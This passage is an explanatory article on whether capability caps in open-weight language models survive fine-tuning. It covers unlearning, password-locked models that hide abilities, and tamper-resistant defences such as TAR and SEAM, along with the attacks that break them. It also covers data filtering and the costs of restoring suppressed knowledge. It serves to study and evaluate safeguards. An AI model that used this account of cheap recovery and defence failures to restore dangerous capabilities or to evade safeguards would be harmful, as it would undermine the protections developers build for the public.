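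Neither attack required the victim to live abroad or use old software. The weakness also threatened Americans, whose encryption the export rules were never meant to limit. Bhargavan warned in slides about the work that obsolete cryptography can cause harm decades later.

Capped AI models could cause a similar problem, especially where the cap reduces an ability that defenders also need. A company might build a vulnerability scanner on an open-weight model with reduced cyber ability. Until someone replaced the old weights, the scanner would keep missing flaws that attackers with better models could find, even if the model's developer had since published a stronger version.

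## Can fine-tuning bring back a capability that was suppressed after training?

Fine-tuning usually brings back most of a capability suppressed after training, often with very little data. The capability is generally still in the released file, just as the code for strong encryption was still in Netscape's export browser. Researchers have tried to make suppression last by training models to withstand fine-tuning, but outside testers have broken these defences sooner than the designers' results suggested. Training a fresh model to imitate the suppressed one has worked better in small experiments, but it takes more than half the compute needed to train the model again.

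### Why later training hides more than it erases

A model learns a subject over billions or trillions of words, and the knowledge is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. Suppression is brief training at the end. The weight adjustments shrink as the error falls, so they more or less stop once the model's outputs look right. Often the quickest way to reach a low error is a small change that diverts the answer just before the model produces it. After that, further training barely changes the knowledge behind the answer.

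Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this in a best case for suppression. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, so it responded to Korean almost as if it had never seen any. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. The same thing happened when they suppressed multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract.

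So a developer can't confirm that knowledge is gone by checking that the model answers like one that never had it.

### The objectives of refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training shows the model harmful requests with a refusal as the correct response, mixed with ordinary requests and helpful answers. A simple version minimises

loss = −log p(refusal | harmful request) − log p(helpful answer | ordinary request),

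where p is the probability that the model assigns to that text. Each term is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The harmful answer doesn't appear in the formula, so a model can reach a very low loss while still knowing it. Some versions do compare the refusal with a harmful answer, but they only teach the model to prefer the refusal.

Unlearning aims at the knowledge itself. The developer collects a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of text on everything else. One common method, gradient difference, minimises

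loss = −L_forget + L_retain,

where each L is the model's prediction error on that set. The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at the forget set. If it gives the right word a probability of 90%, its error is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. Pushing the probability down to 1% raises the error to 4.6. The error has no upper limit, so the training can go on damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the right answer, and the retain term has to hold the rest of its abilities in place.

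Maximum entropy avoids the runaway error by pushing the model towards giving every possible next word the same probability:

loss = L_uniform + L_retain.

A third method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's intermediate values in a random direction for text in the forget set and keeps them close to their original values for text in the retain set.

A model can meet any of these objectives by changing its answers while keeping the underlying knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, points out that methods that change a model's weights assume question-and-answer tests show how much knowledge remains. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model would have passed such a test.

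### Models that perform only with a password

Nobody knows for certain how much ability most models' weights contain. The password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* are an exception, because the researchers put the hidden ability there themselves. They locked several models with about 7 billion parameters, as well as the tiny ones described earlier. These larger models imitated a much weaker model unless given the password, which let them write good code, solve mathematics problems, explain mistakes in programs and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

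The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. On tasks that require long answers, a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. A model can't learn to program from one solved problem, so nearly all of that ability must already have been in the weights. Restoring performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a page of code and is easier to memorise. An experimenter who used only multiple-choice questions might therefore overestimate how much data it takes to restore a capability.

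Training on examples from one subject also unlocked much of the others, even in models that the researchers had given a different password for each subject. A developer that suppresses two fields in the same way therefore can't count on one staying locked after the other is unlocked. But training on examples from subjects that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

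The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Locked models trained on answers from an older, weaker model overtook that model but often stayed well below their full ability, however many answers they saw. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to check answers but no examples. It restored most of the coding ability but did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a model so poor at the subject that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. A cap might therefore last longer on an ability that few people can demonstrate and that the locked model almost never shows by accident.

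However, a password lock is a simple rule, and the researchers warn that other hidden abilities may be less prominent in a model and harder to draw out. The experiments show that fine-tuning can undo this kind of lock, but they don't establish whether unlearning leaves as much of a capability in the model.

### Relearning some facts to test others

Fine-tuning a model on the forgotten subject is an obvious test of unlearning, but a recovered score doesn't show that the knowledge was still there, because the fine-tuning may have taught the same facts again. Counting the training steps doesn't distinguish the two cases, because nobody knows how many steps a model that never learned the subject would need.

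In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) separated hidden knowledge from newly taught knowledge by using facts that don't help in guessing one another. One collection consisted of twentieth-century events and their years, since knowing when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated treaty. They made a model unlearn all the facts in a collection, fine-tuned it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If retraining on some dates brings back others, the others must still have been in the weights.

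In terms of mutual information, the knowledge about V available to someone with the weights and T is

I(V; weights, T) = I(V; T) + I(V; weights | T).

The design makes I(V; T) close to zero, so almost anything recovered about V comes from the second term, the weights. Training on T still helps because the model suppresses both groups of facts in the same way. The training weakens this suppression in general, so the model also gives the answers in V.

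Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Meta's Llama 3 8B. They tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The first two lowered its scores sharply, while wrong answers had less effect. They tested three collections of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, and each time retraining on T brought the score on V most of the way back. They report the result as

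recovery rate = (score of the unlearned model on V after retraining) / (score of the original model on V after the same retraining),

and it was at least 88% for every method, provided that the unlearning had not cost more than 5% of the model's general accuracy.

This rate differs from the recovery fraction R because it doesn't subtract the capped score. Suppose the original model scores 64%, unlearning lowers that to 30%, and retraining raises it to 57%. The recovery rate is 57/64, or 0.89, but R is 27/34, or 0.79. On a four-option test, even a model that had lost every fact would guess about a quarter of the answers correctly, for a recovery rate of 25/64, or 0.39. The 88% rate therefore overstates the share of lost performance that came back, though that share was still large. Each test group had only 157 questions, and Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in a score at up to 5.5 percentage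 points.

Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when the unlearning method RMU was applied strongly enough to reduce the model's general accuracy to 25%, which would make it useless as a product, retraining still recovered most of the dates it was meant to forget.

The result was different for facts the model had learned in a late round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught them to the model, and then made it unlearn them. Retraining undid RMU as before, but recovery rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%. A model that had never been taught these facts reached 31% after the same retraining, so much of that recovery may have been guesswork. Facts added late may be less deeply embedded in the model and easier to remove. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts like these, which can make a method look more effective than it would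 be on knowledge from pretraining.

Deeb and Roger's design also can't prove that a fact is gone. If a separate mechanism suppressed each fact, retraining on one set of facts (T) might not recover the others (V). They tried to build such a case by making a model withhold some people's birthdays while still giving others'. Its score on the withheld birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, about the same as its score on the birthdays it still gave.

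A more important limit for capability ceilings is that the method works only on separate facts. Nobody can divide programming into two unrelated halves, so the method can't show whether a suppressed skill is still in the weights. The caps that Moonshot and MiniMax describe concern hacking, which is mostly a skill. The best evidence on skills comes from the password-locked models, which needed fewer examples to recover coding and mathematics than to recover multiple-choice knowledge.

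### Training against simulated attacks

If ordinary suppression gives way to a little fine-tuning, a developer can try including the fine-tuning in the objective. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with a method called TAR. They first suppress the unwanted knowledge by an existing method. Their software then repeatedly makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, measures how much the copy has recovered, and adjusts the original so that the next attack recovers less. In simplified form, TAR minimises

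loss = λ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + L_retain(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR for a penalty that is high when the attack succeeds. The number λ sets how much resistance counts against general ability.

The choice of penalty mattered a great deal. When the team rewarded a large error after the attack, the model learned to make the attacker's error rise sharply for the first few steps, after which it quickly fell again. This satisfied the formula without making the model resistant. Rewarding uncertainty (maximum entropy) instead eventually blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

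Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge related to dangerous work but not itself dangerous. They ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most 500 steps long. The table gives their average results for TAR and RMU, with R calculated from those scores.

| Field | Method | Original score | Capped score | Score after fine-tuning | R |
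|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | RMU | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 0.86 |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 0.17 |
| Chemical security | RMU | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 0.91 |
| Chemical security | TAR | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | −0.07 |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 0.75 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 0.22 |

TAR did far better than RMU in all three fields, but the averages overstate its protection, because someone restoring a model can try many attacks and keep the best result. If 24 attacks left the score at 27% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be only 30%, even though the cap had failed. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance was uneven against methods that train only a small part of the model, and against some attacks unlike those used in its training.

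The chemistry and cybersecurity results are also less informative than the biosecurity ones. The original model scored only 21 to 23 points above guessing in those two fields, so it had little knowledge to hide or restore. A much larger model would have more knowledge of both fields.

TAR also considerably reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions, by 10.6 percentage points on average and by 12.6 in the biosecurity experiment. RMU reduced it by less than 2 points each time. A developer that used TAR to impose a domain ceiling would also impose a mild general ceiling, and customers might prefer a rival's model.

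The team also used TAR to protect refusals, with much weaker results. After fine-tuning attacks, the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful test requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version.

### What outside testers found

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined several defences meant to survive fine-tuning and warned against relying on them too heavily in their current state. Casper and colleagues cite this work in their 2026 survey as evidence that a defence can stop some attacks but fail against others, and that results are sensitive to the attacker's training settings. A team testing its own method may therefore report it as durable only because it didn't try the settings that break it.

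In their survey, Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning undoes ordinary unlearning within dozens of steps. Designers of stronger defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in outside tests the best have lasted around several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues base this partly on tampering tests that Che and colleagues published in 2025, which included methods designed to resist tampering. The gap between the designers' figures and the outside results may be smaller than it looks, because one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples.

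*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps on a fairly small model cost about $200, so 500 would cost $10. If the cost per step rose in proportion to size, 500 steps on a model a hundred times larger would cost $1,000, a tiny fraction of its training cost. But it is uncertain whether a larger model would need the same number of steps. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes as models grow, and the experiments described here used language models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

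Scores taken only before and after fine-tuning can also hide large differences in how much fine-tuning a model needed to recover a capability. Two models might both return to 60% by step 500, although one got there at step 30 and the other at step 480. *TamperTest*, a framework for comparing defences, evaluates the model throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one number.

A newer defence, SEAM, tries to make restoration ruin the model. It relies on gradients, which show how a small change in the weights would affect the model's error. If g_harm is the gradient for harmful text, g_ordinary the gradient for ordinary text and η the size of a training step, then one step of harmful fine-tuning changes the model's error on ordinary text by about

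−η × (g_harm · g_ordinary).

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. Their product is then negative and the whole expression is positive, so each step towards the harmful material makes the model worse at everything else. Someone could still restore the dangerous answers, but the model would be too damaged to use them well.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained their own versions of SEAM and TAR to protect refusals in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Using simple methods that involve no fine-tuning, they raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from typically under 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence and the test. TAR generally resisted these methods better than SEAM. The figures measure willingness to answer, not how much suppressed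 knowledge could be restored. They do reveal a gap in both defences, which were designed to resist fine-tuning and left the knowledge from pretraining in the weights. Adding a defence against one of the methods lowered the success rates by 10% to 20%.

### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh one

A third model in Lee and colleagues' bilingual experiment points to a more promising approach. It started from random weights and learned only by copying the English-only oracle's outputs. When the researchers later fine-tuned it on Korean, it learned about as slowly as the oracle did. Although its outputs matched those of the formerly bilingual model, it had no hidden Korean ability to recover.

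A developer doesn't usually have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment using ordinary unlearning to suppress a capability. They then distilled the suppressed model into a new one with random weights. In most cases, the new model kept the wanted abilities and resisted relearning the suppressed capability far better than the model it had copied. The new model learns about the old one only through its outputs, so by the data-processing inequality, it can't inherit much of that capability if those outputs reveal almost nothing about it. Here a company distills its own model, which differs from outsiders copying a stronger model to gain its abilities.

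A distilled model can only be as good as the suppression that preceded it. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the original model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, the skills it was meant to suppress. Maximum entropy did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%. Distilling the RMU model produced a model that was less resistant to fine-tuning than the one distilled after maximum entropy, but more resistant than a model that had only been through unlearning.

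Starting from random weights means repeating much of the original training. To save some of it, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the suppressed model instead of discarding it, then repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × noise,

where β sets the size of the noise and α runs from 0, which leaves the model intact, to 1, which replaces it entirely with noise. If α is 0.6, β is 0.1, a weight is 2 and its random noise value is 1, the new weight is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.86. More damage made relearning slower but the repair longer, so a developer can choose how much resistance to pay for.

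At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing. If a full training run takes 100 units of computing, a developer that wanted both a private full model and a capped public one would need 160 to 180 units with UNDO, compared with 200 for two separate runs. The true reduction may be smaller, because Lee and colleagues measured computing by the number of training steps, and distillation also runs the suppressed model at every step to produce the outputs for copying. By the rule of thumb used earlier for MiniMax's M4, that adds about a third, which would bring the computing for the second model to between 80 and 107 units.

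UNDO may reduce data labelling more than it reduces computation. Retraining on filtered text requires classifying the entire pretraining dataset, while UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of it. A developer that already plans to distil its large model into a smaller, cheaper one could also suppress the capability first at little extra cost.

The strongest results come from models with about 100 million parameters and from abilities that are easy to separate, such as Korean and English. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. It slowed relearning in every case, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly 5 points, and other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. The researchers blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's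 original training. Longer training might close the gap, but nobody has shown this for a model large enough to need a ceiling. A developer that knows in advance what it wants to leave out can avoid the second run by filtering the pretraining data.

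## Does a ceiling hold better if the knowledge was never in the training data?

Filtering a subject out of the training data gives a more durable ceiling than suppressing it afterwards, at least for factual knowledge. In a 2025 experiment with 6.9-billion-parameter models, filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training. But even that much fine-tuning was a tiny fraction of the original training. The filtered models could also still answer questions on the missing subject when the prompt contained the relevant text. Filtering looks less promising for skills such as hacking, which a model can partly learn from ordinary programming.

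### From a keyword list to a filtered model

A developer that wants to filter its training data first chooses a subject and collects examples of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose the biology topics in WMDP, the benchmark that Tamirisa and colleagues used to test TAR. The benchmark's creators had also assembled 24,453 scientific papers on these topics. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out technical terms from most of the papers and discard any terms unrelated to biological risk, which left 6,178.

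Simple software searched about 410 million web documents for the terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained few or none of them. A small neural network trained on labelled examples could then classify the remaining 8% to determine which to keep. The network was slower, but it had so few documents to process that even the most thorough version of the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

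The team then trained models from scratch on what was left. Their "strong" filter removed every document that the keyword search had flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training. For the last 50 billion, which contained more science, it kept flagged documents that the neural network classified as harmless. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the team used some documents twice in the filtered models' training to replace what had been removed.

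Finally, the developer tests the unwanted subject and general ability separately. Guessing scores about 25% on the biology questions here.

| Model | Biology, answers shown together | Biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

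Results differ between the two biology formats. A model that sees all four answers can sometimes find the right one without knowing any biology; for example, choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remained. The models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing when they had to rate each answer separately.

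The filters did almost no damage to general ability. However, the unfiltered model knew little biology, because the team stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full benchmark. The scores show that filtering can take about ten points off a model with modest knowledge, but they don't show how well it would work on one with expert knowledge.

Anthropic also ran a filtering experiment in 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute says reduced harmful capabilities while maintaining beneficial ones. The institute considers training data curation one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models, though it is not neutral, since its researchers took part in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

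### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal values when it processes text on the unwanted subject. They also tested a version of circuit breaking hardened against manipulation of those values. Before any fine-tuning, both versions worked about as well as filtering.

The team then fine-tuned all the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the missing biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, a sign that the knowledge was still in the weights. The filtered models' biology scores stayed the same, so those models apparently had little hidden biology knowledge to recover.

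Fine-tuning on the WMDP papers themselves was a harder test, because it supplied the missing knowledge. The team continued for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted far longer than those with circuit breaking. The rule of thumb used earlier for MiniMax's M4, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives the cost of this fine-tuning compared with the original training:

original training: 6 × (6.86 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 operations

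fine-tuning: 6 × (6.86 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

share: 1.3 × 10^19 / 2.3 × 10^22 ≈ 0.055%, or about one part in 1,800.

The team's largest fine-tuning attempt took 17 hours on two GPUs, the chips that train models. That is 34 GPU-hours, or about 0.2% of the roughly 15,600 needed for one original training run. If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, the attempt cost roughly $100 and the training run $47,000. Full recovery may take more fine-tuning than this. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more for little extra money.

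They expect the training material to be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP collection of papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and they estimate that a good dataset for restoring a dangerous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. That estimate is uncertain because the WMDP papers were already published, and much of the money went toward choosing them and writing questions. As a precaution, the team did not publish the documents its filters had removed.

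### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text and misses short unwanted passages in documents about other subjects. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tried filtering single tokens. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and tried to preserve biology, which is closely related.

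A news report about a war might contain two sentences on an outbreak of disease. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole report, while a token filter can remove just the medical words. Rathi and Radford tested two kinds of token filtering. In one, the model could read the medical words but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they also replaced the words with a placeholder, so the model never saw them. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to ability in biology.

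They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the answer was about a thirtieth of the original computing after document filtering, and less than a 7,000th after replacing single tokens. To see what this means, suppose that developers train each model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing. Training compute then grows with the square of the number of parameters:

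C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N².

A 7,000-fold reduction in compute therefore corresponds to a model about √7,000, or 84, times smaller. The 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 21 million parameters. After document filtering, it matched one with about 330 million.

The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but hardly changed on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model learned in the first place, not how much fine-tuning it would take to teach the model medicine.

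### How much text brings a subject back

Estimates of how much training it takes to recover filtered knowledge vary greatly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on filtered versions of English Wikipedia. One filter removed articles on biology, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned the models until they could predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. This took 85 million tokens of biology after the first filter and 92 million after the stricter one, roughly two thirds of the about 137 million that the unfiltered model had read.

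In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that a model could recover a filtered subject with far less fine-tuning. They removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web pages, trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on the rest, and then fine-tuned it on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. After 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, it could predict PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model.

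Glarou and Jaggi also combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. This raised the amount of fine-tuning needed about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, and barely changed how well the model predicted general text. The table compares the results from both studies, with each share based on the specialist text alone.

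| Model | Missing subject | Method | Specialist text needed | Share of original training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 million parameters | Biology | Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens | 0.35% |
| 254 million parameters | Biology | Filtering biology articles | 85 million tokens | 2.3% |
| 254 million parameters | Biology | Filtering related subjects too | 92 million tokens | 2.5% |
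| 1.03 billion parameters | Medicine | Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| 1.03 billion parameters | Medicine | Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 0.001% |
| 1.03 billion parameters | Medicine | Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% |

The difference probably has more to do with the tests than with the filters. One novel's worth of text can teach a model the layout, stock phrases and most common terms of medical papers, which helps it predict the next word, but it can't contain the medical knowledge in billions of tokens of web pages. The unfiltered model had learned medicine mainly from web pages, so its score on PubMed papers was easy to match. The Wikipedia models had a harder score to match, because the unfiltered model had trained on many articles of exactly the kind in the test.

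The low figures are less alarming for a capability ceiling than they look, because a model can predict medical prose well without giving correct medical answers. O'Brien and colleagues' questions come closer to measuring whether answers are correct. Still, the low figures are a reason not to call document filtering durable based on one test. Rathi and Radford used PubMed in a similar way and found that their largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as one that had gone through unlearning. Replacing single tokens instead of filtering whole documents raised that to 13 times.

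Filtering leaves a bigger gap in a larger model's knowledge, but the larger model needs less fine-tuning to close it, relative to its original training. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a document-filtered model with 113 million parameters needed 0.13 million tokens to catch up. The billion-parameter model needed slightly fewer, although its original training used about nine times as much text. As a share of original training text, the larger model therefore needed about a twelfth as much as the smaller one. With suppression added, larger models needed more text to catch up, but the amount grew slightly more slowly than the training text did. No model in these experiments had more than 7 billion parameters, so they offer little guidance for one the size of Kimi K3.

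### What the classifier misses

A filter can miss unwanted text or remove harmless text, and reducing one error usually increases the other. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search caught 98% of the relevant documents in their tests, but in the more varied of two test sets, 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. If 1% of their 410 million web documents were relevant, a search that missed 2% of those would leave in 82,000, or one in every 5,000 documents overall. A larger model might learn more from each one.

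Rathi and Radford added errors to their token labels. When the labels were already accurate, even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text. A large enough model still learned most other subjects from what remained, though it became somewhat worse at all of them.

Shilov and colleagues tried a different way to cope with labelling mistakes. They reserved a small part of the model for biology, the unwanted subject, and deleted that part after training. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved part, and the rest of the model learned to work without it. Unlabelled text could change any part of the model. But once the reserved part had begun to specialise, unlabelled biology text mostly changed that part too, so deleting it also removed much of what the model had learned from text the labels had missed.

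The experiment used a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted language, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the reserved part was deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. An ordinary filter would have let all 144 million tokens into the training. The leakage also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

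On Wikipedia, deleting the reserved part gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping general knowledge than either filter did. Recovering the lost biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after the stricter filter. The method needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability as an ordinary model.

It could also reduce the computing needed to make two versions. A developer could keep the complete model for approved users and publish a copy with that part deleted. If an ordinary training run takes 100 units of computing, producing both versions would take about 106, compared with 200 for separate runs and 160 to 180 for the distillation method UNDO. This assumes that the complete version performs as well as an ordinary model, and Shilov and colleagues have only early results on that. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the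 idea to several removable modules, each holding a different capability, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering when the labels were complete, and much better when they were not.

These methods work for open-weight models only if the developer deletes the reserved part before publishing, because switching it off would leave the knowledge in the file.

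### What users can put back

A model that never learned a subject can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract because, although they lacked facts about biology, they could still understand a scientific text and find an answer in it. In terms of the data-processing inequality, the abstract is outside information, W, and using it requires no training.

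Circuit breaking did better on this test because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering therefore partly offset the weaknesses of each. But none of the defences held when the team both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

A model with a search tool can look up information that was missing from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the added danger is limited, because anyone with the search tool could read the same pages without the model. This argument is convincing for a single fact that is easy to find, but weaker when the hard part is knowing what to search for or combining information from many papers. Their test did not measure these harder cases, since each answer was in one abstract.

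Further training can also add omitted public data back into a model. Developers trained some biological sequence models, which learn patterns in genetic sequences instead of text, without certain viral data before releasing them, and further training has partly restored the missing ability. As long as the omitted data remains public, leaving it out mainly creates work for whoever wants to put it back. The exclusion would protect more if the data were hard to obtain.

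A model may be able to infer some of the filtered knowledge from the data that remains. Casper and colleagues point to research in which models inferred general facts from hints scattered across their training data, and they ask whether a dangerous capability could emerge from documents that a filter had correctly approved. They conclude that filtering out a whole field of science works better than filtering out a niche topic. This makes sense if a model can learn much of what it needs for the niche topic from the surrounding field. It also makes a narrow ceiling harder to build, because the developer may have to remove much useful science along with the part it wants to exclude.

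### Knowledge, behaviour and skill

Filtering works best on knowledge that comes from a small and recognisable set of documents. A model is unlikely to work out an obscure laboratory result from unrelated text, so removing the papers that report it takes away most of the model's chance to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering succeeded with specialist biology but has done less well with toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. Rudeness requires few precise facts, and a model can pick it up from almost any large collection of human writing. In some studies, models trained without toxic text were easier to trick into bad behaviour.

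Hacking takes many of the same skills as ordinary software work. Programmers and hackers both have to understand how a program handles its input, notice when it does something unexpected and trace the cause. A filter can remove articles about particular attacks from the training data, but it would also have to remove much of the programming text to keep a model from learning those skills, and that would make the model a poor programmer.

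Filtering out medical documents barely affected how well Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter model answered general questions, but made it noticeably worse at questions about biology, a neighbouring subject. None of the experiments filtered out cybersecurity. Defensive security is probably much closer to hacking than biology is to medicine, since defenders look for the same flaws that attackers exploit.

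Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 81% on Moonshot's hacking test after the company removed cyber material from its training. Moonshot may have wanted only a small reduction in hacking ability, so the result doesn't show how large a reduction filtering could achieve.

Such a model may also be easy to improve, because a program can often quickly check whether an attempt to exploit a flaw succeeded. Someone could therefore train the model by reinforcement learning without expert examples. As with the password-locked models, this works best when the model already succeeds some of the time, and one that passes four fifths of a hacking test would have plenty of successes to learn from.

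## How can a developer tell before release how far a model could be raised?

A developer can estimate this by trying to raise the model's capabilities with the methods and budget it expects a capable outsider to have. OpenAI did so in 2025 before it published gpt-oss-120b. The model's biology scores rose considerably, but its hacking scores barely changed. A test like this shows one level that outsiders could reach, but it can't rule out a higher one. The developer therefore has to leave a margin for what its testers missed and for techniques that people discover later.

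### Where the extra performance comes from

Besides fine-tuning, users can make a released model more capable by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a terminal for running programs. They can write supporting software, called a scaffold, that splits a long task into steps, keeps notes and returns error messages to the model. They can also use more computing power on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by collecting several attempts and picking the best.

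The amount of computing a model uses per answer can greatly affect its score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the larger model's scores at three settings for how long it reasons. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, it scored 50.4% at the lowest setting and 92.5% at the highest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, longer reasoning raised the score from 5.2% to 14.9%, and adding tools raised it to 19.0%. The weights were the same throughout, so a developer that tested only the lowest setting would badly underestimate what the model can do.

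Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily tell which one worked, as with an exploit that either opens a system or doesn't. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

OpenAI counts one of its hacking exercises as passed if the model solves it at least once in 12 attempts. A model that solves an exercise 5% of the time would therefore pass it about 46% of the time.

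The best-known estimate of gains after training is from 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results on more than a dozen techniques. For each one, they asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

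CEG = C′ / C,

where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute that would have brought a model without the technique to the same score. In one case, a better way of choosing among a model's answers to mathematics problems added 8 points. A model trained with about 200 times as much compute had scored 20 points higher. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the technique was worth

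200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times the original compute.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, although some made each answer about 100 times more expensive.

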